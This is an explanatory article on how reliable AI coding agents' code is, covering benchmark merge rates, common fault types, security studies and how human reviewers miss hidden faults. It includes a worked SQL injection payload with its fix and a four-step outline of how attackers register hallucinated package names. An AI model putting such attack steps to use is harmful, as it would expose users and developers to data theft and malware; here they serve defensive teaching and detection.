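| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The first and last models in the table are about ten points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0. Models that seem similar by a looser standard can therefore differ a lot in how often a demanding maintainer could use their work.

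Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 49.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% in the same comparison, though at a lower effort setting. The effort setting limits how much a model reasons before it answers. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down. At its "high" setting, it cost $6.72 and roughly matched the best result of Claude Opus 5.5. METR paid its developers $150 an hour in 2025, and at that rate $6.72 buys less than three minutes of a person's time, so checking a change can easily cost more than producing it.

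### A score is not a merge rate

It is tempting to read 49.1% as the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, but the share that clears every blocker is probably higher. Failing patches score zero and passing ones score at most one, which gives:

Score = pass rate × average score of the passing patches

The pass rate therefore cannot be lower than the score. If the passing patches met 80% of their rubrics on average, a score of 49.1% would mean a pass rate of 61%. If they met 90%, the pass rate would be 55%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition also publishes a separate pass rate. That is the better figure for a team estimating p.

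Even the pass rate is for unusual work, since Cognition chose the tasks because they are hard and allows no second round after a maintainer's comment. The standard may also be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits found subtle faults in the original. Human contributors would probably fall well short of 100% too, as they did in METR's study.

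Cognition sells a coding agent and has a commercial interest in which qualities count as good code. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the rubrics. However, its published results rank other companies' models highest, and METR, which sells no coding agent, found a similar gap between how much code passes tests and how much is mergeable. The general finding is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

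### What this means for routine tasks

Most tasks that developers delegate are easier than the ones in these benchmarks. Results from FrontierCode 1.0 give a rough estimate of how much better a model does on easier tasks. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100, so it must have averaged about 87% on the other 50 ((150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) / 50). This is approximate because Cognition reports each set at the effort setting where the model scored best, which may differ between sets.

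The same model, under the same strict rules, scored 13% on the hardest third of the tasks and about 87% on the easiest. Current models are better, and removing dead code or adding a standard form is often simpler than any task in such a benchmark. For routine work with a clear description, a p of 0.9 or more is plausible, but no study has measured it directly with maintainers and current agents.

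In the earlier worked example, delegating a one-hour task broke even at a p of one third if checking was perfect, and at around 0.8 if checking missed 30% of faults. For the easiest FrontierCode tasks, p is above both thresholds. In METR's study, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 55% even among patches that had passed the tests, which is above only the first threshold. Delegating work of that difficulty would save time only if the reviewer caught nearly every serious fault.

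The right standard also depends on what the code is for. Someone who needs a script to rename 300 files once can run it on a copy of the folder and check the result. The script doesn't need to follow a project's conventions, and the high success rates on simple function tests are a fair guide. If the same script will go into a library that other people will maintain for ten years, the maintainer's standard applies, however routine the task.

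A team can estimate p from the share of its recent agent changes that reviewers accepted without asking for a correction. Franzen suggests two similar measures: how long a change takes to get through review, and how often somebody has to redirect the agent. Small samples give only a rough estimate. If reviewers accepted 24 of the last 30 changes, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. The sample has to include only changes that somebody actually read, or the rate will measure how lenient the reviewers are.

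## The mistakes to look for, including security flaws

A reviewer who knows which mistakes an assistant tends to make can look for them directly instead of reading every line equally closely. People make nearly all of these mistakes too. Security flaws need separate attention because code can do everything its user asked for and still contain one.

### Seven kinds of fault

The table sorts common faults by what went wrong, with an invented example of each from the online shop.

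| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread intent | Asked to hide sold-out products from the search page, the assistant deletes them from the catalogue |
| Wrong edge case | The average rating works until a product has no reviews, when the program divides by zero |
| Invented function or package | The code calls `order.refund_partial()`, which the payment library does not have |
| Duplicated code | The assistant writes a new sales tax function although the shop already has one |
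| Unneeded change | Asked to correct a spelling mistake on the checkout page, the assistant also renames variables in six files |
| Poor error handling | When the bank's server does not answer, the code marks the order as paid |
| Slow or hard-to-maintain design | A page listing 200 orders queries the database 200 times instead of once |

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies, the latest from June 2026. Of these, 83% reported functional faults, where the program does the wrong thing, and 59% reported faults in reliability, speed or maintainability. These percentages are shares of studies, so they don't show how often an assistant makes each mistake. Most of the studies tested GPT models, many of which are now several years old.

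The survey cites a poll of 34 practitioners and researchers, who considered syntax errors the easiest to fix. They had more trouble diagnosing misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and missed edge cases. In one of the survey's examples, GPT-3.5 wrote a function to check whether a set of labels was all lower-case or all upper-case, but the function crashed when a label was a number. Misunderstandings were also the hardest to repair, because the developer had to rewrite the prompt or much of the code. Nobody seems to have measured how often current agents misread a request, although METR's maintainers found patches that passed every test without resolving the issue.

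Duplication is easier to measure. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 projects, each with five successive requests that built on earlier code. After the first request, 13.8% of the projects contained a function that repeated the logic of an existing one. After the fifth, 50.8% did, though the share of tests passed barely changed. The agents opened at least 98.9% of their own earlier functions that they should have reused, but called only 67% to 86% of them, depending on the model and scaffold. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared agents with humans by scoring how closely new code in pull requests repeated other code, and the agents' average score was 1.87 times the human average. A repeated function can later cause the same trouble as the shop's second copy of the delivery rule.

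The evidence on unneeded changes is only indirect. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 40% of agents' pull requests had several purposes, compared with 12% of human ones, but a second purpose can be useful, such as adding a test. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that, among functions and other named pieces of code that were later removed, those added by agents had lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 for those added by humans. Some of the agents' additions were probably unnecessary from the start, though projects that use agents may also change faster.

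### Comparisons with human code

According to CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), pull requests written with AI contain about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. That figure depends on how CodeRabbit counted issues, and the company sells an AI code review tool, so it gains if developers worry about AI-generated code.

The company checked 470 open-source pull requests from GitHub for signs that AI had helped write them. It found signs in 320 and assumed that people had written the other 150 alone. IT Brief UK reported that the company then counted issues using its own classification, which covers logic, maintainability, security and performance. The pull requests with signs of AI help averaged 10.83 issues each, and the others averaged 6.45.

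The count includes review findings of any kind, from unclear names to wrong calculations. The largest overall difference was in readability, where the AI group had more than three times as many issues. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common and gaps in error handling nearly twice as common. Excessive reading and writing of data was about eight times as common, but CodeRabbit found few performance problems in total.

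Counting issues per pull request also makes longer changes look worse. For example, a 100-line change with 10.8 issues has fewer issues per line than a 50-line change with 6.45. However, some of the supposedly human pull requests may contain AI-generated code, which would make the measured difference too small.

Studies that tracked the code over time found more favorable results. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 human ones, all from December 2024 to July 2025. Within 90 days, projects reverted (undid) 11.5% of the merged human changes, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged pull requests introduced bugs less often than human ones, although the difference was statistically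 significant in only one of the four stages they compared. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug there. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict.

None of these studies assigned tasks at random, and people may give agents the easier ones. Automatic counts of defects can also depend heavily on a single rule. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran a standard checking program on Python code and found 429,247 defects in the human samples, more than in ChatGPT's but fewer than in the Qwen model's. One rule, about accessing parts of a program meant for internal use, accounted for 202,259 of the defects in the human code. Without it, the human total would have been close to ChatGPT's.

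CodeRabbit's result and the low revert rates can both be accurate if reviewers correct many of the extra issues before merging. The 1.7 figure is therefore some evidence that AI-generated changes need more review, but a team should not use it to estimate how many more defects will remain after review.

### Why these faults are hard to see

Because a language model predicts likely code, even its faulty code tends to have sensible names, tidy formatting and a familiar structure. People who are confused about a problem often leave signs of it in their code, such as an awkward workaround or a comment that ends in a question mark. Reviewers will find fewer of these signs in an assistant's code.

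Agents also fix the most visible faults themselves by responding to crashes and failed tests. The faults left when they submit a change are more likely to be ones that cause no error.

Assistants can also introduce errors by following common patterns when the local system differs from most published code. Many programs store times in UTC, the international reference time, and convert them for display. Suppose the shop stores order times in local time instead. An assistant that follows the common pattern will shift every order by an hour or two, so the daily sales report will list some late-evening orders under the next day. A test with an order placed at noon will still pass, and the conversion will look correct to anyone who doesn't know how this shop stores its times.

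### How user input can change a database query

A security flaw is even harder to notice, because the program may work perfectly for every honest user. SQL injection is one of the best-known examples. Programs use the language SQL to send requests to many databases, and an injection flaw lets a user's input change the request.

Suppose the shop has a page where customers enter their email address to see their orders. An assistant might write:

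```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The code puts the address between two quotation marks and sends the result to the database. For a customer called Ana, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'
```

It returns Ana's orders, as it should. Now an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address. The first quotation mark in this input closes the one that the program opened, and the database receives:

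```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The condition now matches orders whose email is empty or for which 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the page shows the attacker every customer's orders.

The repair is to send the request and the address separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database sets the structure of the request first and then treats whatever the user typed as a plain value, so it looks for a customer whose email address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

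Both versions give Ana the same page, so a test with a normal address passes on both. A test with `o'neil@example.com` would expose the flaw, because the apostrophe causes a database error in the first version. A reviewer can also find it by looking for places where the code joins user input to a command, for example with a plus sign.

### The first security studies

In August 2021, when Copilot was still a preview, it suggested code with this flaw for a login page. The example comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, for which Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs that a careless programmer could easily complete in an insecure way. They collected up to 25 of Copilot's suggestions for each one, checked the resulting 1,689 programs with the scanner CodeQL and by hand, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

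That figure applies to situations chosen for their security risk, not to all the code Copilot wrote. The researchers also had no human control group and did not check whether the programs worked. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that a 2023 replication found the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. The researchers asked 47 people, mostly students, to do short tasks such as adding a row to a database table, and randomly gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. On four of the five tasks that the researchers analyzed, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than those without it. People with the assistant were also more likely to believe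 their code was secure. Participants who gave the assistant detailed instructions and told it which functions to use wrote more secure code.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the control group had only 14 people. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* also describes another experiment from that period, which found only about 10% more security bugs in C programs written with an assistant. The finding about confidence may last longer because it concerns people, and someone who believes that code is secure has little reason to check it.

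### Vulnerability rates for current models

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including ones running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in existing software. Each vulnerability became three tasks, with the code that contained it removed at a different scale in each (a function, a whole file or a large part of the project). The agent had to rewrite the missing code from a description of what it should do, which never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

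The agents produced working code on 74% to 91% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best on the combined measure, at 25.1%. In one attempt, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a part of a Java program that imports uploaded files in YAML, a common text format for data. The agent wrote 207 lines, compiled the program, added 33 checks and fixed a fault they revealed. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used the YAML reader's default settings, which let an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Two other agents switched on the reader's safe mode. A reviewer would have had to know about that setting to see the problem.

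The results varied widely with the type of weakness. These are averages over all six agents:

| Weakness | What secure code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for the data | 34.3% |
| Injection | Keep user input from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Check who is allowed to do what | 18.3% |
| Request forgery | Refuse to fetch internal addresses that a user supplies | 2.4% |
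| Information exposure | Leave private data out of the response | 0.7% |

Agents did best when the protection was a general programming precaution, such as checking the length of a list. They almost always failed when it depended on an unwritten rule, such as which customer data a page may show. The shop's maintainer can check for these failures by asking who could misuse a new page and what it would reveal.

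The researchers chose places where a vulnerability had already occurred and favored large, complicated cases, so their result doesn't mean that three quarters of all AI-generated code is insecure. Because the original developers had got every one of these cases wrong, the benchmark can't show whether people would do better. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since.

A second study shows how much the rate depends on the test. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) had 32 models complete 119 single functions in which a security mistake was possible, 100 times each. Among the newest large models, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of answers worked but were insecure. On the tasks of Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but insecure code 64% of the time.

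Newer models were generally safer, but nearly all of them still wrote user input into a program's log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Some weaknesses had returned. When asked for a text search, older models had compared plain text, while the newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's input as a search pattern. An attacker can write a pattern that keeps the server busy for a very long time. The researchers therefore advise developers to repeat their security checks every time they change models.

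Field data on security are less alarming but less thorough. Kraishan searched the added code for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as a password written directly into a program, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, though its pull requests were several times longer. A pattern search can't find a missing permission check, the kind of flaw that Wu and colleagues found agents rarely avoid. By contrast, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found a vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications that people had built mainly by prompting an AI. That number is hard to interpret without a comparable audit of human-written applications.

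### What prompts, libraries and existing code change

Asking for secure code helps a good deal. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

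The security reminder hardly changed the share of code that worked, so it is worth adding to a team's instruction file. Most results were still insecure, though, and *SecureForge* (2026) also reports that leading models write insecure code when asked for secure code. The reminder did little to reduce request forgery and information exposure. An agent can't infer from "be secure" that the shop's support staff may see a customer's address but not their birthday, so the developer has to state such rules.

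The choice of library can matter more than the prompt. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied code that checks the digital signatures on login tokens, which prove that a user has signed in. Across all models, 73% of the working solutions in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted signature method before it will read a token, while the insecure solutions in other languages accepted methods they should have rejected. A team can get similar protection by giving the assistant a safe function for each risky job, such as database access, and telling it to use nothing else.

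Existing code can make an agent's output less secure. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, security did not get worse for any of the six agents when they went from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a project, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most, to nearly a third. This may be because the code around a missing function leads the agent to recreate the original, vulnerable design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that each flaw an agent imitates can become a template for the next. If a reviewer finds an unsafe query in a new change, it makes sense to search the older code for the query it may have come from.

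Scanners such as CodeQL catch some of these flaws, but a clean result is weak evidence that the code is secure. In an early test that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's samples, while people who read the same code found it in 74%.

### Invented packages and how attackers use them

Most invented names are harmless because the program stops with an error. An invented package name can be dangerous. A package is a bundle of code that developers install by name, usually from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular packages and waited for someone to make a typing error. With language models, they can register the models' errors instead, a practice known as slopsquatting:

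1. The attacker asks models many programming questions and collects the package names in the answers that don't exist.
2. The attacker registers one of these names and uploads a malicious package. This takes only an email address, and neither registry reviews first uploads.
3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model suggests the same name.
4. The developer or an agent installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

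*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. In April 2026, five models each answered about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist at the time, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. An earlier study put the same questions to 2024 models and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, with a rate of 3.6% for the best model. The leading models have therefore improved little, although the best open models have caught up with them.

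Small models that developers run on their own computers can do far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a very small DeepSeek model invented 36% of the Python packages it named, while a version five times its size invented 13%.

Churilov's five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered just one of these could reach users of several companies' products. Few attackers seem to have tried so far. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, and at least one of these packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

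A program can catch package names that nobody has registered by extracting every package name from the code and install commands and looking each one up in the registry. Churilov's checks made 14,821 such requests without an error, so looking up the few packages in a typical change takes almost no time. The program must allow for packages whose registered name differs from the one used in code. For example, Python programs import scikit-learn under the name `sklearn`, so a simple lookup can report correct code as a mistake.

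The lookup stops working once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names small local models invented were already on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. A second check could therefore compare new packages with the team's approved list and refer the rest to a person, who can look at each package's age, publisher and any malware reports.

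Both checks have to run before installation, because malicious code may run before a reviewer has seen the change. Churilov tested models that only wrote answers. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can choose another, but it gets no error if an attacker has registered the name.

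## Checking by reading the code

A program can catch an invented package name by looking it up, but usually a person has to read the change to notice that an agent misread the request or left out a permission check. People often miss these faults. In a 2026 experiment, programmers fixed only 39% of the hidden faults in an agent's code, and they were usually confident in the faulty work they handed over.

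### What a reviewer does

Suppose customers of the online shop can now return single items, and an agent has written a function that refunds an item's price. The reviewer first works out what the change is for from the issue, the description and the code. Here, a customer who returns one item should get back what they paid for it.

Next, the reviewer follows an example through the code. A customer bought three mugs at 10 euros each and returns one, so the function looks up the price of a mug and refunds 10 euros. The reviewer then compares this with the rest of the system and remembers that the shop stores discounts separately. A customer with a 20% discount paid 8 euros for the mug but would get back 10.

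The reviewer also has to look for what is missing. Nothing in this change stops a customer from claiming a refund for the same mug twice. No line is wrong, so someone who checks only the lines that are there may miss the problem.

If a colleague had written the function, the reviewer could ask why it uses the full price. The colleague might have forgotten about discounts, or might know that another function subtracts them later. The reason is harder to find out when the code is generated. A participant in an early study of Copilot said that a human author can explain their thinking, whereas how Copilot had arrived at its code was a mystery. A current agent will give a reason if asked, but the model produces it after writing the code, and it may not match what led to the code.

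The developer who requested the change may not know why the code was written that way either. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 software professionals in Bangladesh for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*. Sixteen had found it hard to work out the reasoning behind AI-generated code, and seven of them blamed missing comments or documentation.

Asking an AI to explain the code may not make reading it easier. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand code, whatever the size of the program or the reader's experience. The paper attributes this to readers having to compare the AI's account with their own understanding, while still having to understand the code themselves.

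### Finding faults in Copilot's code

The eye-tracking study that included the Copilot participant is one of the few to measure how many faults people fix. For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair code in three small Java projects. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make 12 typical mistakes, such as giving a lion feathers in a program for managing a zoo. Participants had 20 minutes per project and could use Copilot.

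The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group. Of the 14 people in the other group, 11 never realized that a model had written the code. The group that was told also reported more effort and spent more time looking closely at the code.

All the participants knew they were supposed to find and repair faults, so a reviewer who expects a change to be fine may well find fewer.

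### Hidden faults in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied conditions closer to normal work with an agent. Its 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each used a coding agent to write six short functions. They could read, edit and run the code and question the agent. They could also run automatic checks, which had to pass before they could submit a function. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

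The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each participant got two correct functions, two with a fault that made the checks fail, and two with a hidden fault that the checks did not catch. In one task, the function should have added up a member's charges and subtracted refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the total should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not.

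Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result, or 39%. They nearly always did some checking beyond the required minimum, but much of it could not have exposed the fault:

| How far participants got | Hidden faults, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
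| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more faults in other ways. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had the evidence on their screen but misread it.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether participants had fixed a fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 hidden faults they failed to fix. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into fixing the fault, so the difference overstates how much longer the successful participants spent looking for it. The successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which may mean they were reading and thinking.

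Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The worked example in the time account used an assumed catch rate of 70% for imperfect checking. At 39%, the same one-hour task would take about 97 minutes on average, including the time spent later on faults that checking missed.

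The 39% average is a poor guide to detection rates in general, because the rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks and a different choice of faults could have produced a very different average. The functions were also short, and the researchers had planted the faults. Maintainers know their system better than these participants knew their tasks, but they also have to review much larger changes.

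Neither experiment included human-written code, so they didn't test whether people miss more faults in AI-generated code than in a colleague's. No published experiment appears to have measured how many faults professional maintainers find in current agents' changes to projects they know. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), who are preparing an interview study called *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, say the field also lacks a coherent theory of how professionals judge this code.

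### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. The first is following wrong advice. For example, a reviewer might merge a faulty refund function because the agent recommended it. The second is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer overlooks the fault because the automatic checks passed.

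Effort seems to play a large part in whether people correct AI mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favorably. Correcting code usually takes more than a click, so the effort probably deters code reviewers too.

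The evidence from programming is more limited. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work on their own projects and looked for signs of bias in 2,013 actions. Of the actions that involved a language model, 12.6% showed "suggester preference", a category that includes automation bias, and 19.3% showed "instant gratification". These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted what the developers did and said, and they don't show how many faults the developers accepted because of these biases.

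Habit may also affect whether developers accept a suggestion. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 66,329 code suggestions at a large technology company and found that a developer's past acceptance rate was one of the best predictors of whether they would accept the next one. However, someone who writes mostly routine code may accept many suggestions because most of them are right.

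Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that attention fades after a success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, so this is a hint at most, but it agrees with older research on automation, which found that people monitor a system less when it is reliable.

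Reviewers can also be too suspicious. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a brain-imaging and eye-tracking experiment in which students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written. In another experiment it cites, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The label "AI" or "human" had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Complexity may therefore be a bigger problem for reviewers than excessive trust in AI.

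### What developers say they do

Jahan and colleagues also surveyed 137 software professionals, and 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. Manual review was the most common method, at 78.1%, while 46.0% ran automated tests and 35.0% wrote additional tests.

Self-reports like these are weak evidence of careful checking. Nearly all participants in the hidden-fault experiment could have truthfully said they had verified the agent's work, yet they missed most of the faults. In the same survey, 47.4% reported reduced code review quality as a problem with AI-assisted development, and one respondent described submitting AI-generated code without review because of a deadline.

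Reviewers also say they hold AI-generated changes to a higher standard. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for a change by an AI than for one by a person. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. Similarly, 29.3% would pause the review of an AI's change because it was unclear who was responsible for the code, compared with 14.6% for a person's.

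### What the records of reviews show

GitHub records show a smaller difference than the surveys suggest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in the AIDev dataset. Of these, 61% had received no review. Of those that had, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools, 10% only by people, and 31% by both.

The 61% reflects the projects as much as the agents. In projects with both kinds of pull request, 29% of the agents' changes and 35% of the human ones had no review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones.

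In these projects, about a quarter of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% of comments on human changes. Most of the rest were classed as human review, but that category includes remarks as brief as "thanks", so its size doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

Reviewing has become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% in early 2026. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, however, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests lacked an independent reviewer. Agents' changes therefore appear to get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but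 less if the developer counts as the author.

The same paper cites a study that found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. Both trends can occur if more changes get a review but each review becomes more superficial. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects has grown while the number of human review comments per line has fallen. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

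*3100 Opinions* used a language model to help analyze thousands of blog posts and forum threads on code review. From these, it developed a theory that AI's effect on software quality depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organizes its reviews. The theory summarizes what practitioners argue, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

### Depierre's case against reviewing everything

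Depierre argues against reviewing everything, because people can concentrate for only so long. Depierre distinguishes careful review from the quick review common in the industry, which mainly spreads knowledge and enforces surface rules. Code from an assistant that often makes mistakes needs careful review.

Depierre draws two limits from research on careful review. Reviewers tire after about an hour and find few further faults. They also find few faults if they read more than about 400 lines an hour. Depierre guesses that most people can manage two one-hour sessions a day, which gives a limit of about 800 lines, including tests, settings and boilerplate. Reviewers of AI-generated code may also be overconfident, so their reviews may achieve less than they think.

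One developer interviewed by Jahan and colleagues generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't opened every file. At 400 lines an hour, reading all of the code would take more than 160 hours, or about 81 working days at two one-hour sessions a day.

The limits come from reviews of human-written code, as Depierre acknowledges, and the number of sessions per day is a guess. Even if these figures correctly limit how much code a developer can review, delegating can still save time. Suppose a difficult change of 200 lines would take a day to write. Reading it would take half an hour at Depierre's maximum speed, or two hours at a quarter of that speed, so delegating can save most of the day if the code is usually good. In OpenAI's *GDPval* test, reviewing took experts about a quarter as long as doing the work, though most of that work was not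 programming.

Tests can also do part of the checking. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) found that people reported less mental effort in judging generated code when the assistant also produced tests. A test gave them a concrete example to think about and left them with fewer suggestions to evaluate. But people may check no further once the tests pass. One participant in the experiment with hidden faults stopped there, assuming that the solution was correct because the checks had passed.

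Another reply is that assistants make fewer mistakes now than when Depierre wrote the piece, about a year before publishing it in July 2026. Fewer mistakes make each review less likely to end in a rewrite, but people also pay less attention when they seldom find anything. A better assistant can therefore save time even while its reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

Depierre's argument is strongest against large volumes of complex code that someone promises to read in full. It is much weaker for small changes that are hard to write but easy to check, and for mechanical changes that a program can largely verify.

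### Practices that help

The evidence best supports keeping changes small. In the experiment with 385 developers, participants accepted more wrong code when it was complex. Small changes also fit within Depierre's limits. A developer interviewed by Jahan and colleagues gave the agent small, specific tasks and said reviewing the results was "not much of a hassle". Splitting a large change helps only if each part makes sense on its own, because a reviewer who sees the refund function without the discount code can't notice that they conflict.

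Reviewing an agent's plan before it writes code is popular, but its effect is less certain. Of the 20 people Jahan and colleagues interviewed, 11 reviewed or refined the plan first. A reviewer who reads "refund the item's list price" in a plan can spot the discount problem without reading the function. Jahan and colleagues did not measure whether reviewing plans reduced faults, and a reviewer still has to check that the code follows the plan.

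It probably also helps to decide what could go wrong before looking at the agent's solution. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on a wrong recommendation if they had to make their own decision first. For the refund function, a reviewer could first write down three cases to try, such as a discounted item, a second claim for the same item and an unpaid order. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, tested this and found the fault.

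Showing reviewers what they missed may improve their later checks. Participants in that experiment saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but more of their checks addressed the specific risks of the task. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

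Labelling AI-generated code helped the participants in Tang and colleagues' study but had no clear effect in the larger experiment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing labels when nearly every change has one. Where agents write most of the code, a note on which parts a person has already checked would probably be more useful.

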